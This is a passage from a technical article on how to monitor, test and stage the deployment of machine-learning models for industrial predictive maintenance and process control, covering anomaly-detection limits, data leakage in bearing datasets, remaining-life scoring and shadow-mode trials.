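An autoencoder compresses the readings in a narrow middle layer before it reconstructs them. For n readings x₁ to xₙ and reconstructions x̂₁ to x̂ₙ, the anomaly score is usually

L = (1/n) Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)².

Engineers train it on healthy data and assume that it will reconstruct faulty data badly.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that this assumption can fail. They prove that for PCA and for autoencoders without nonlinear layers, some points arbitrarily far from the training data have zero reconstruction error. The last row of the exchanger table is such a point. Both readings are five standard deviations high, but they still lie on the usual line, so Q is zero. PCA users can catch it with T², but an autoencoder scored only by its reconstruction error has no equivalent.

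Bouman and Heskes then trained small nonlinear networks on artificial data with two variables. These networks also reconstructed some points far outside the training data almost perfectly, as well as points in the gap between two clusters of normal data. A plant that runs at two loads could produce such a gap. Measuring how unusual a point looks in the network's middle layer did not always help detect these anomalies. The experiments used artificial tables and images, so they show that the failure is possible but not how often it happens with plant sensors.

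Earlier studies that Bouman and Heskes cite also found that autoencoders easily learn to reconstruct faults present in the training data. For example, if a heat exchanger was already half fouled when engineers collected "normal" records, even a perfect network would treat that much fouling as healthy.

### When the monitor receives the same faulty data

A better formula cannot detect a fault that does not show up in the monitor's inputs. The controller holds the outlet thermometer's reading at 60 °C, so a CUSUM on that reading stays near zero however far the true temperature drifts. The CUSUM has to run on something the controller does not hold constant, such as the valve position or a residual that includes it.

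Monitors usually take their data from the same historian as the maintenance model, so a drifting inlet thermometer distorts both the model's predictions and the monitor's baseline for normal operation. A second inlet thermometer does not help if it drifts at the same rate, because Q stays near zero and T² rises just as it would if the stream were hotter.

A learned controller's bad choice can also fall within the monitor's bounds. Operators may have run the stream anywhere from 58 to 64 °C over the years, depending on the product. If an energy optimiser holds it at 64 °C, every reading is within the historical range. A CUSUM chart would detect the change in average, but engineers normally reset the chart after a deliberate setpoint change because it would otherwise stay in alarm. 64 °C then becomes the chart's baseline, and nobody is warned about the smaller safety margin.

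A monitor that receives temperatures and power but no count of starts may also miss a chiller switching on and off twenty times a day, because each state is ordinary on its own.

### Watching a model for unusual predictions

CISA and ASD's ACSC give an example of how to monitor a maintenance model that can read plant data but cannot change anything. The model recommends when to take equipment down for maintenance. The example uses statistical process control, which includes methods such as control charts, to find outliers in the downtime the model predicts, along with dashboards and an audit trail of inputs and outputs.

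In a hypothetical example, if a model's predictions of a machine's monthly downtime have averaged 10 hours, with a standard deviation of 2 hours, the three-sigma limits are 4 and 16 hours.

| Situation | Downtime really needed | Prediction | Chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy machine, accurate sensors | 10 h | 10 h | Silent |
| Worn machine, drifted sensor hides the wear | 30 h | 10 h | Silent |
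| Worn machine, accurate sensors | 30 h | 30 h | Alarm |
| Healthy machine, a sensor's units changed | 10 h | 45 h | Alarm |

The chart detects the change of units and would detect many other software faults that make predictions jump. But it misses the most dangerous case, the worn machine with a drifted sensor, because the wrong prediction is within the normal range. The chart also raises an alarm when the model correctly predicts that a machine is worn. If staff take every alarm as a sign that the model has malfunctioned, they may ignore a correct warning of wear.

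The chart also doesn't work well when predictions go wrong gradually. If sensor drift lowers the predicted downtime by 0.02 standard deviations a day, the delays are the same as for the thermometer, under the same assumptions.

The agencies also advise training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses, and they want owners to know the conditions in which a model fails. The chart shows only whether a prediction is unusual for that model. To find out whether the prediction is right, staff need information that did not go into it.

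### Too many alarms

If a plant monitors 1,000 channels and takes one reading a day from each, a false-alarm rate of one in 370 means healthy equipment sets off an average of 2.7 false alarms a day, or about 81 in a 30-day month. If two real faults also set off alarms that month, only about 2% of the alarms are genuine. The agencies therefore advise comparing false positives with the base rate of true ones. They also warn that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

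More frequent scoring produces more false alarms. Blakely's detectors produced up to one score every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. At that pace, a single detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives about three false alarms a day, and at 1% it gives about 29.

Reducing false alarms across the plant's 1,000 channels to a combined rate of one in 370 days requires widening each channel's limit from 3 to about 4.7 standard deviations. The median delay in detecting the drifting thermometer then rises from 59 days to more than 140.

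Requiring several abnormal readings in a row is another common remedy. *OperAItor* confirms a fault only when T² or Q stays above its limit for three consecutive samples. With half-minute samples, this filters out isolated spikes and adds little delay. On the thermometer's daily chart, the same rule would delay the alarm to well over 100 days, because early alarms for a slow drift come from isolated readings that noise has pushed over the limit. In *OperAItor*'s initial protocol, a saturated controller alone does not trigger a decision, so a coolant valve stuck fully open would have to show up in T² or Q first.

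Combining the 1,000 channels into one T² and one Q statistic greatly reduces false alarms but causes the dilution described earlier. A better compromise is to group related sensors, such as the eight or ten around one exchanger, and keep separate charts for the few quantities whose slow change matters most.

### How detectors perform on real plant data

Detectors look better on simulated plants than on real ones. In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) tested 30 detectors, 26 of them based on deep learning, on two distillation processes in pilot plants at the Technical University of Munich. Average scores were far below those usually published for the Tennessee Eastman simulator. No detector was consistently best, and the ranking changed with the process and the measure of accuracy.

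Blakely compared 11 detectors on the same simulator and on the sodium loop, which has 143 channels. The study is about cyberattacks, but one of the artificial disturbances was a drifting sensor with occasional dropouts. Each detector could flag at most 0.1% of healthy samples. On the simulator, the best classical detector and the best neural network both flagged every sample with the drifting sensor. On the real loop, the classical detector still flagged them all, but the neural network flagged only about 10%. An alarm that went off only when a reading left its permitted range gave no false alarms but missed most disturbances until they were very large.

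These results don't establish that CUSUM or PCA will catch slow drift in a refinery. The dropouts may have been easier to detect than the drift. Blakely added the disturbances to recorded data, so no controller reacted to them. Blakely also tested the detectors on a period that was in their training data. The loop ran almost entirely at steady state, and Blakely expects neural networks to do better in plants that often start up, shut down or change products.

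Detector rankings carried over from the simulator to the loop better than detection rates did, though about 22% of detector pairs swapped order. Rankings varied more between types of disturbance than between the two plants. For a maintenance engineer, this suggests choosing a detector for the kind of fault that matters most and keeping a second one that measures something different.

Other comparisons don't consistently favor either side. Alamir and Dion cite a comparison of up to sixteen detectors on five benchmarks in which no family of detectors was always best. Older statistical methods did better overall when less than half of the training data was available. PCA detected no faults in the manifold-fitting paper but performed strongly in Blakely's study. Both used versions of the same simulated plant, so the choice of faults and settings must matter a lot.

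Researchers have had little real data for testing whether anomaly monitoring catches these failures. *NoBOOM* (2025) provides labelled records from a running BASF process and claims to be the first collection of real chemical-process data for anomaly detection. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Process-Complex Industrial Time Series* (Krasnikov, Meitz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem for industrial machinery, because working machines go through many operating stages and their data vary more than the usual benchmarks.

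Labels from real plants can also give an early detector a poor score. Alamir and Dion point out that operators often mark a machine as faulty only when they notice the effects. If a detector finds slow wear three weeks earlier, its correct alarms during those weeks are counted as false positives, and an engineer choosing by score may reject it.

### Trend tests, balances and independent measurements

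A trend test asks whether readings have been moving steadily in one direction. The simplest version fits a straight line to the last n daily readings and compares its slope with the slope's standard error. For independent readings with standard deviation σ, this is

SE = σ × √(12 / (n(n² − 1))).

| Days of readings | Slope that equals three standard errors | Total change over that time |
|---|---|---|
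| 30 | 0.063 σ a day | 1.9 σ |
| 60 | 0.022 σ a day | 1.3 σ |
| 90 | 0.012 σ a day | 1.1 σ |
| 365 | 0.0015 σ a day | 0.5 σ |

A trend test detects the drift of 0.02 σ a day later than the CUSUM does, because the slope takes about 65 days to reach three standard errors. The trend test is better at detecting much slower changes. With a year of readings, it can detect a total drift of only 0.4 °C in a thermometer, provided engineers store the original readings and do not subtract a moving average first.

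The formula again assumes independence. With a day-to-day correlation of 0.8, the test needs about twice as many days. The seasons also produce trends. A line fitted to readings from any thermometer exposed to the weather will slope upward from January to July, so engineers should test residuals that account for temperature, or compare the same months in successive years. A trend also doesn't show whether the sensor or the machine has changed.

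The heat balance between the stream and the coolant can help with that because it rests on conservation laws, not the plant's past data. Suppose the hot stream gives up 50 kW for each degree it cools. It enters at 80 °C and leaves at 62 °C, but the outlet thermometer reads 60 °C. The stream appears to lose 1,000 kW, while the coolant gains only 900 kW. If each heat flow is uncertain by 2%, the uncertainty in the difference is about 27 kW, so a 100 kW mismatch is unlikely to be due to chance.

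The heat-balance mismatch grows even though the controller keeps the outlet reading constant. If the outlet thermometer drifts by 0.1 °C a week, the mismatch grows by 5 kW a week and reaches twice its uncertainty after about 11 weeks. Fouling in the exchanger would not cause a mismatch if the sensors were accurate. But if the coolant flow meter also came to read 11% high over the same period, the mismatch from the thermometer drift would disappear.

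An independent measurement avoids most of these complications. A technician could hold a calibrated thermometer against the outlet pipe once a month. If that comparison is accurate to within 0.5 °C, a drift of 0.1 °C a week would produce a difference of 1.3 °C by the third visit, which is hard to attribute to measurement error. The second thermometer needs its own calibration history, because two instruments calibrated against the same faulty reference will agree even though both are wrong.

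None of these checks would flag the optimiser's setpoint of 64 °C when every sensor is accurate. Someone has to decide the smallest acceptable margin below the safe limit and set an alarm on that margin. If the minimum were three degrees, the alarm would go off on the first day.

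## Testing a model before it is deployed

Before a maintenance model goes into service, engineers score it on records they kept out of its training. That score predicts the model's performance in the plant only if the test resembles the model's job there. Many published tests don't, mostly because of how researchers divide the data.

### The same bearing in both sets

Suppose a sensor records the vibration of a damaged bearing for ten seconds, and engineers cut the recording into ten one-second pieces. A random split might put eight pieces in the training set and two in the test set. All ten come from one bearing at one speed, so a model can match the test pieces to the training pieces by traits specific to that bearing, such as how it was mounted. The model can then score perfectly without having learned to recognize damage in other bearings, and fail when the plant installs a new one.

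This is a form of data leakage, a misleading link between a model's inputs and the correct answers that comes from how people collected, divided or processed the data. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues list several others in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025). Engineers may rescale the readings using averages from the whole dataset, including the test records. They may also try twenty models on the test set and report the best score, which is partly luck. The usual remedy is to choose the model on a separate validation set and use the test set only once.

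Splitting recordings by operating condition can leave the same bearings in both the training and test sets, even though it looks stricter than splitting at random. For example, engineers might record every bearing at every motor load, then train on the low-load recordings and test on the high-load ones.

Leakage can also lead engineers to choose the wrong model. Vieira and colleagues generated artificial data in which a few features reflected damage and many others only identified the bearing. The best possible accuracy on new bearings was 90.3%. When the test included bearings from the training set, a logistic regression scored above 90.3% and seemed better than a small decision tree. On new bearings, the tree was better if the training set included at least four bearings.

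### Inflated scores on the Case Western data

The most widely used bearing data come from Case Western Reserve University in the United States. Researchers there made small pits in bearings with electric sparks, installed them in a motor test bench and recorded each one at several loads. The collection has many damaged bearings but only one healthy pair.

*Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) describes two earlier attempts to measure how much accuracy is inflated when the same bearings appear in both the training and test sets. Hendriks and colleagues first split the data by load, and neural networks classified 95% of samples correctly. When they split it by pit size instead, which keeps each damaged bearing in one set, accuracy fell to 53%. Abburi and colleagues found that a simple classifier's accuracy fell from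 85.8% with a random split to 69.5% with one that separated the damaged bearings. Even the lower figures may be too high, because the same pair of healthy bearings was still in both sets.

Those comparisons have a weakness, which is that a stricter split usually leaves fewer bearings to train on. That alone could lower the score. Vieira and colleagues therefore trained each model once and changed only the test data. They scored the models by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model ranks a random sample with a given fault above a random sample without it. Guessing gives 50%. These are the averages for neural networks that received the raw vibration signal:

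| Test data | Case Western | Paderborn | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only bearings absent from training | 63% | 54% | 87% |
| Includes training bearings in a new condition | 100% | 87% | 90% |
| Unused parts of the training recordings | 100% | 99% | 100% |

The Case Western gap somewhat overstates the effect of leakage. Each damaged bearing in that dataset has a single pit size, so both the bearing and the pit size used to test the models in the first row were absent from their training data. Each of those models had also trained on only three recordings. The Paderborn result is better evidence because those bearings wore out naturally in accelerated life tests and the models trained on far more recordings.

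Ottawa's smaller rise in the second row has at least two likely causes. Only some of the test signals came from bearings in the training set. The Ottawa data also included recordings of every bearing both healthy and damaged, so a model could not tell whether a bearing was damaged just by recognising it.

Flawed data splits are still common. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers from 2025. Eight split the data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one didn't explain its split. Sixteen of the 18 reported results of 98% or more. The sample is small and only partly random, but earlier reviews also found flawed splits in over 90% of papers.

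Deep learning's reputation in this field may therefore come partly from leakage, since large networks memorise data easily. With bearings properly separated between training and test sets, a random forest using hand-chosen features averaged 85% on the Case Western data and the neural network at most 75%. The network did better on the Paderborn and Ottawa data, so neither method is always better.

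A model with an AUROC of 85% can still raise many false alarms. To catch 90% of each type of fault, that random forest would have raised false alarms on 27% to 42% of the samples without the fault.

### What to hold out

The right way to split data between training and testing depends on what will be new to the model when it is in use. If the plant replaces bearings, the test should use bearings that are absent from the training data. If the company plans to install the model on new machines, engineers should test it on machines whose data was entirely excluded from training.

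Plants often don't record which bearing was in which machine, so Vieira and colleagues suggest holding out all the data from certain sensors rather than from certain bearings. But a sensor can pick up vibration from neighbouring bearings, so it is safer to hold out groups of nearby sensors, or an entire machine if there are several.

To test for sensor drift and plant changes, engineers train on earlier records and test on later ones. This split cut a random forest's F1 score from 0.98 to 0.56 in the gas-sensor study by Schaller and colleagues. Engineers should also leave out of the training set any readings whose labels depend on events in the test period. If a model predicts failure within 30 days, the label for a reading on 20 June depends on what happens up to 20 July, so a split on 1 July would exclude all of June's readings from training.

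Engineers can also hold out data from a season, a product or a range of loads to test how the model behaves outside its training conditions. A bad result may be a reason to restrict where the plant uses the model.

Holding out machines for testing leaves fewer to train on. Vieira and colleagues found that adding bearings to the training set improved scores even when they kept the total number of training samples the same. But with few bearings left to test on, the score depends heavily on which ones they are. Across 100 different splits of the Paderborn data, the best network averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, so a single favorable split could easily have given 93%.

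Comparing the model with a simple baseline also helps. In *Fault Prognosis of Turbofan Engines*, Cohen, Huan and Ni (2023) predicted the remaining life of simulated jet engines, most of which last between 60 and 100 flights. They tested on engines that were not in the training data, and their best network's error was 38% lower than in earlier work on the same split. One of the network's inputs was the number of flights already flown. If lifetimes were spread evenly between 60 and 100 flights, subtracting this number from 80 would give an average error of only about 10 flights, without any sensor readings. A model should beat that kind of estimate before anyone attributes its accuracy to sensor data.

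### Scoring an estimate of remaining life

A model's average error over a machine's whole life can be low even when its predictions are bad near the end, when the planner most needs good ones. Researchers have therefore designed measures that track the predictions over time.

| Hour | True remaining life | Prediction | Within 50 hours | Within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 h | 520 h | No | No |
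| 200 | 300 h | 340 h | Yes | Yes |
| 300 | 200 h | 245 h | Yes | No |
| 400 | 100 h | 115 h | Yes | Yes |
| 450 | 50 h | 70 h | Yes | No |

*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) defines the prognostic horizon as the time between the first acceptable prediction and the failure. With a tolerance of 50 hours, the first acceptable prediction is at hour 200, so the horizon is 300 hours. A single prediction that is accurate by chance can produce a long horizon, so engineers should also check that later predictions stay within the tolerance, as they do here.

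Alpha–lambda accuracy uses a tolerance that shrinks as failure approaches. With r as the true remaining life and r̂ as the prediction, a prediction counts as correct if

(1 − α) × r ≤ r̂ ≤ (1 + α) × r.

Lambda is the point in the machine's life at which someone checks the prediction. Alpha is the allowed error as a fraction of the remaining life, commonly 0.2. With 100 hours left, any prediction from 80 to 120 hours is therefore acceptable, and with 50 hours left, the range is 40 to 60. In the table, two of the five predictions pass, so the accuracy is 40%. This measure treats early and late predictions alike, whereas NASA's scoring function penalises late ones more.

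Many models output a probability distribution instead of one number. For these models, *Uncertainty-aware Remaining Useful Life predictor* (2021) describes a version of the measure that equals the probability the model assigns to the acceptable range. Suppose 100 hours remain and the model predicts a normal distribution with a mean of 110 hours. The score is 0.72 if the standard deviation is 15 hours, but only 0.37 if it is 40 hours, because more of the distribution then lies outside the range.

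Measures with the same name can be calculated differently. Relative accuracy usually means one minus the error divided by the true remaining life, so a given error lowers the score more as failure approaches. *Physics-Informed Condition Monitoring of SiC Power Modules* (2026), which is about electronic power switches, instead divides the error by an index that rises to 1 at the end of life. If a switch has used 90% of its life and the model estimates 95%, dividing by the life used gives a relative accuracy of 94%, but dividing by the life remaining gives 50%.

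If a model predicts a range for the failure time, its coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside that range. A 90% interval should contain the true failure time for about 18 of 20 machines. If it contains only 14, the intervals are almost certainly too narrow, because a model with correct intervals would do that badly only about 1% of the time. Coverage has to be judged together with width, since an interval from zero to ten years covers nearly every case but is useless. It should also be checked separately near failure, because overall coverage can look fine even when coverage there is poor. For example, if intervals cover 98% of cases during the first nine-tenths of life and 50% in the last tenth, overall coverage is 93%.

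Warning lead time is the time between an alarm and the failure it predicts. *Survey of prognostics methods for condition-based maintenance in engineering systems* (2019) uses the term "prognostic distance" for a similar quantity. If a replacement part takes 72 hours to arrive, a warning 60 hours before the failure can't prevent the stoppage, however accurate it is. Engineers should report the share of failures with at least 72 hours' warning, because the average lead time can exceed 72 hours even when many warnings come too late. They also need to report false alarms, because an alarm that is always on would meet the 72-hour requirement for every failure.

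Maintenance cost combines these effects. *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance* compares the cost per day under a model, R, with the cost if every failure time were known exactly:

M = (R − R_perfect) / R_perfect.

Suppose a planned replacement costs 5,000, a failure costs 100,000, and ten machines would each last 100 days. With perfect predictions, each machine would cost about 50 a day. If operators follow the model's predictions and replace all ten at day 80, the cost is 62.5 a day and M is 0.25. If one of them runs to failure instead, the cost is about 177 a day and M is 2.5. Because one failure among ten machines raises M tenfold, a small test gives an unreliable estimate of the true cost.

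### One alarm that counts as two hundred

Many tests of anomaly detectors use a scoring rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags at least one sample during a labelled fault, the rule counts every sample in that fault as detected. This is reasonable in that an operator needs only one alarm to start investigating, but the rule can give a high score to a detector that works no better than chance.

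Suppose a test has 10,000 samples, including five faults that last 200 samples each. A useless detector flags 1% of samples at random. On average, it flags 10 of the 1,000 faulty samples and 90 of the 9,000 healthy ones, which gives an F1 score of about 0.02. But it has an 87% chance of flagging at least one sample during any given fault, and point adjustment then counts every sample in that fault as detected. On average, about 870 faulty samples count as detected while the false alarms stay at 90, so the F1 score rises to about 0.89.

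The inflation grows with fault length, so it is worst for slow degradation. The same random detector is almost certain to raise an alarm during a fault that lasts 1,000 samples. The rule also hides delay, because an alarm in the last minute of a fault counts as much as one in the first.

A fairer method counts each fault once and reports the detection delay and the number of false alarms separately. The random detector would still catch 87% of the faults, but it would also raise about 14 false alarms a day, which is too many for practical use.

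### What a few failures can prove

If a model catches all ten failures in a test, its miss rate could still be high. Suppose it misses a share p of all failures. The chance that it catches n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which that chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Failures in the test, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
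|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The model that caught both failures in the Porto metro data could therefore still miss most failures. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, a model has to catch about 300 failures in a row. If it misses one, the test has to include 473 failures. A plant with ten failures a year would need 30 years to collect 300, and its equipment would change several times in that period.

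These figures assume independent failures. Ten bearings from one faulty batch may all fail in the same way, so catching all ten is little evidence that a model will catch other kinds of failure. Taking more readings from the same few machines doesn't solve this. The simulated engine data that Cohen and colleagues used have over 63 million time steps, but from only 90 engines with seven failure modes. Most of the modes have a set of ten engines. If 40% of those were held out, a model could be tested on only four failures of that kind, and catching all four would still be consistent with a miss rate as high as 53%.

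Evidence about false alarms is easier to collect because machines are healthy most of the time. If a detector runs for T machine-years without a false alarm, the highest plausible rate is about 3/T false alarms per machine per year. After 30 machine-years, that limit is one false alarm per machine every ten years, which could still mean 100 a year in a plant with 1,000 machines.

Companies can pool failures from several plants, but only if the machines and the ways they fail are similar enough. Otherwise they have to create faults artificially.

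### Injected drift and simulated wear

The easiest stress test is to add an error to accurate sensor records. Engineers can make one sensor's readings drift upward or downward at several rates, then measure how much the predictions change and how long any alarm takes to sound. They should test every important sensor in both directions. The simulated drift also has to last as long as real drift would in the plant, which is longer than the 96-hour windows that Windmann and colleagues used.

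Adding drift to recorded data can give the wrong answer when the sensor is part of a closed loop. Suppose the heat exchanger's outlet thermometer drifts over 20 weeks until it reads 2 °C low.

| Test | Outlet reading | Valve position |
|---|---|---|
| Drift added to recorded data | 58 °C | 50% |
| Same drift in the running plant | 60 °C | 44% |

A detector that watches the outlet reading would pass a test on the edited records, where the reading falls and triggers an alarm, but it would miss the same drift in the plant, where the controller holds the reading at 60 °C. To avoid this, engineers need to use a simulation that includes the controller or change the valve positions in the records to match the controller's response.

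Simulated wear has a similar problem, because someone has to decide what wear looks like. Tveten and Stakkeland based their simulated motor faults on a real incident, which is better than inventing them, but one incident can't represent every way a motor overheats. If engineers use the same wear equation to train and test the model, the test mainly measures how well the model has learned that equation.

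Even physical damage can be unrealistic. The Paderborn collection includes both bearings that researchers damaged deliberately and bearings that wore out naturally. Vieira and colleagues report that the collection's creators found that models trained on the deliberately damaged bearings did poorly on the naturally worn ones. All the damaged bearings in the Case Western data were damaged deliberately.

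Simulators of whole machines produce failures that would be too dangerous or expensive to cause on purpose. The turbofan simulator behind Cohen and colleagues' data runs each simulated engine until it fails, so the true remaining life is known at every flight, unlike in airline service. In *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back*, a review of methods that combine physical knowledge with machine learning, Fink, Nejjar and colleagues (2025) warn that a simulator's accuracy limits how well a model transfers to real machines.

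Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the plant's real controller to a simulated process. The simulator sends the controller artificial sensor signals, and the controller's commands change the simulated process. This can reveal problems that a software-only test misses, such as a delayed message, a wrong unit or a command that the real controller limits. It doesn't make the simulated fouling more realistic, because the exchanger is still modelled by equations.

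A simulator also includes only the problems its builders thought of. It may leave out a technician fitting the wrong part, an undocumented change to the control software, or two sensors drifting together. A failure in simulation is worth fixing, but a pass shows only that the model coped with the simulated faults at the sizes the engineers chose.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two models can have the same accuracy and still recommend different repairs. Suppose 50 of a plant's pumps are about to fail, and each model flags 40 of them. If the models miss entirely different pumps, they disagree about 20 of the 50.

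The survival models that Cavus compared on simulated engines came from 22,500 combinations of settings, and all were random forests adapted to survival data. Cavus scored them by the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, and kept those within a set distance of the best. For n engines, the ambiguity is

A = (1/n) × Σᵢ max_f 1[|f(xᵢ) − f_best(xᵢ)| ≥ δ].

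The term inside the sum is 1 if at least one kept model gives engine i a failure risk that differs from the best model's by δ or more, and 0 otherwise. A is therefore the share of engines with such a difference.

The results varied a lot between the four sets of engines. In one set, only five models came within 0.01 of the best Brier score, yet for 80% of the test engines at least one of them gave a prediction that differed from the best model's by 10 percentage points or more. In another set, seven models came that close and none of their predictions differed by as much as five points. The 40–45% in Cavus's abstract is therefore a poor summary, and the detailed results reach 100% for some settings. The measure also tends to rise as more models are kept, because an engine counts as disputed if just one model's prediction differs enough from the best model's.

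These results come from simulated engines and one type of model, so the size of the disagreement may differ in a plant. Engineers can easily repeat the check by training several models with different settings, keeping the ones with similar scores and comparing their decisions at the plant's actual repair threshold. If the threshold is 5% and the models put a pump's risk at 3%, 4% and 13%, a technician should probably inspect it. If the estimates are 30%, 40% and 50%, the plant would repair the pump whichever model it used. Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because models trained on the same drifted readings can all be wrong.

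### Checking a health index against physics

Many life models first calculate a health index, a single number that represents how worn a machine is. Engineers can test, without waiting for a machine to fail, whether this index behaves like wear.

Most wear doesn't reverse by itself, so apart from noise, the index should get steadily worse between repairs. Suppose a model estimates the heat exchanger's effectiveness, which is 1 when clean, at 0.75 in one month, 0.70 in the next and 0.80 in the third, with no cleaning in between. Some deposit may have broken off, but a change in load or a faulty sensor is at least as likely. Engineers can also check how the index changes from hour to hour. Fouling takes months to build up, so if the index jumps whenever production increases, it is partly measuring load.

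Developers can instead build such rules into training. Fink and colleagues describe methods that add a penalty to the training error when a prediction violates a physical law or estimated wear reverses. This helps when failure data are scarce, but they caution that general rules may oversimplify the physics. Penalising reversals also makes the steadiness test much less informative, because the model will then produce a steady index even from poor data.

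Repairs are a better test of whether the index measures wear than a steady decline, which a drifting sensor can also produce. After a thorough cleaning, the exchanger's estimated effectiveness should return to about 1. If it only reaches 0.85 and an inspection finds clean metal, the 0.15 shortfall probably comes from a sensor or the model.

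## Checking a model while the plant runs

Old records can't show how operators will respond to a model's advice or what the plant will do when the model changes a setpoint. Engineers can find out only by running the model in the plant, so it makes sense to release it in stages and limit the harm a mistake can do at each stage.

### Four stages of release

The table gives a possible plan for a program that chooses the heat exchanger's setpoint.

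| Stage | What the plant measures | Who can stop the program | Evidence for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Missing or impossible outputs, errors in predicted readings | The engineers running the test | Few errors across the usual loads, products and seasons |
| Advice to operators | Advice followed and refused, results of the advice followed | Operators, by refusing | Results match the predictions, and engineers understand the refusals |
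| Limited control | Energy, machine starts, overrides, temperature on a separate thermometer | Any operator, or an automatic fallback | Better results than the old controller in similar conditions, including high load |
| Wider control | The same, compared with units still on the old controller | Any operator, or an automatic fallback | None, but the checks continue |

For a maintenance model, control would mean issuing repair orders without a planner's review.

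Shadow mode tests a maintenance model unusually well because nobody acts on the warnings, so repairs don't prevent the failures it predicts. In the example with 1,000 pumps, repairs made the model's precision look like zero, but in shadow mode the measured precision would be the true figure, 80%. No plant should let a dangerous failure happen just to test a model, so someone has to see the most serious warnings and be free to act on them.

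Shadow mode is less informative for a program that recommends setpoints. If the program recommends 62 °C while the plant stays at 60 °C, nobody learns how much energy 62 °C would have saved.

When operators start to follow the model's advice, their choices determine which recommendations get tested. Suppose they follow 60 of 100 recommendations, mostly ones they already agreed with, and all 60 work well. This is little evidence that the other 40 would have worked, and the model would carry those out too if it had control. Operators should therefore record why they refuse a recommendation, and engineers can deliberately try some of the harmless ones that were refused.

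Limited control might mean one exchanger, setpoints between 59 and 61 °C, and only shifts when an engineer is on site. Alternating days between the model and the old controller, as in the 2022 cooling trials, gives a fair comparison. A trial without a limit violation is weaker evidence than it seems, because 90 such days are still consistent with an average of one violation every 30 days. If the trial goes well, engineers should widen the setpoint range or add exchangers, but not both at once, because they wouldn't know which change caused a new problem.

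A model's past performance is only partial evidence of how well it will work after retraining. The retrained model should run in shadow mode for at least a short time before it replaces the old version.

Published field cases cover these stages separately. Evonik's models advise operators, while DeepMind's and Yokogawa's programs had direct control. None of the works discussed here follows one model through all four stages and reports the evidence that permitted each step. They also don't report how often plants inspect machines that a model has rated healthy, or how many plants have switched a model off. Developers and vendors wrote most of these accounts, and they have little reason to publicise a failed release.

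### Calibration, inspection and repair records

A technician's calibration visit checks the thermometer without using any of the model's data. How often to visit depends on how much error the plant can tolerate:

interval ≤ (m − u) / r.

Here m is the margin between the setpoint and the safe limit, u is the possible error of the technician's reference thermometer, and r is the fastest plausible drift. If the optimiser stays 2 °C below the limit, the reference is accurate to 0.5 °C and drift is at most 0.1 °C a week, calibration visits can be up to 15 weeks apart. With a margin of 1 °C, the longest safe interval falls to five weeks. An optimiser that runs closer to the limit needs more frequent calibration, and the plant should subtract the cost of the extra visits from the value of the energy saved.

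A technician should record a sensor's error before correcting it. If a thermometer reads 2 °C low after 20 weeks and the drift was steady, it read 1 °C low in week 10, so a stored reading of 60 °C from that week means the stream was at 61 °C. Engineers can correct the stored readings this way before they retrain the model, but only if the technician recorded the size of the error and not just the word "calibrated".

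Inspecting machines that the model rates healthy can reveal missed faults, but rare ones are hard to find this way. In the pump example, 10 of the 950 unflagged pumps would fail within three months. If technicians inspect 50 of the 950 at random, the chance that they pick at least one of those 10 is

1 − (1 − 50/950)¹⁰ ≈ 42%.

For cheap pumps, the failure log is a better source than inspections for finding failures the model missed. Nobody repairs unflagged pumps before they fail, so the missed failures appear in the log. Inspections are worth the effort on equipment whose failure would be too dangerous to wait for.

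Technicians can record the condition of the parts they remove from flagged pumps, and engineers can use those records to track the model's precision each quarter. Suppose technicians usually find serious damage in 40 of 50 flagged pumps. A count of 37 or fewer would happen by chance in about one quarter in five, so it is no reason to act. A count of 30 or fewer would almost never happen by chance, and could mean that the model is out of date, that a sensor has drifted, or that a new technician judges damage differently.

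### A hotel's valves in shadow mode

*From Data to Valves* describes a system still in the earliest stage. Since 19 September 2026, a learned controller has recommended positions for the chilled-water valves of 104 air-conditioning units in a hotel, but the building's existing control system still moves every valve. The developers checked the log of commands sent to the building and found none from the learned controller.

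Checking the log was sensible, because a status label can be wrong. In an earlier test, 78 of the 104 units showed the learned controller as active when it was sending no commands. That error was harmless, but with the opposite error, an untested program could have moved valves while the screen showed shadow mode.

Shadow mode has already revealed a problem with the training data. In the historical records, the fans in the room units appeared to be always on, but in live operation they were off in 23% of cycles. Otherwise, the recommended valve opening tended to rise with room temperature, as it should, with a correlation of 0.55. The program also produced its recommendations in under 0.2 seconds, well within the five-minute cycle.

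A unit can move from shadow to active mode after at least five hours if its predicted violation rate is below 40%, or when an operator promotes it. If the measured rate later reaches 60%, the unit returns to shadow mode automatically. The gap between the two thresholds stops a unit from switching back and forth. A separate register must list the unit as live before any command can reach its valve. Five hours is very short, so a unit could be promoted after a mild night without having run through a hot afternoon.

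The violations are presumably of comfort limits. If so, the thresholds are stricter than they look. In a simulation of one unit, the comfort violation rate was 57.4% under the historical controls and 42.3% under the learned ones. If the promotion rule counts violations the same way, the learned controller would have narrowly missed the threshold.

A newer version of the controller retrains every night on the building's own records. In a 60-day replay, the developers' first attempt drifted 49 to 90 percentage points from the deployed controller's valve positions. They then added a penalty for departing from the deployed policy and set criteria in advance for four weeks of shadow operation. One criterion is that the median recommendation must stay within 5 percentage points of the deployed policy's. They have not published interim results.

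The system also scores each night's candidate without a simulator. One measure counts how often the candidate differs from the incumbent by at least 5 percentage points in the physically right direction, such as opening the valve when a room is too hot. This measure depends on the room thermometer, so one that reads high would make unnecessary cooling look right. The scoring also uses only Sundays, when guests may use a hotel differently than on weekdays.

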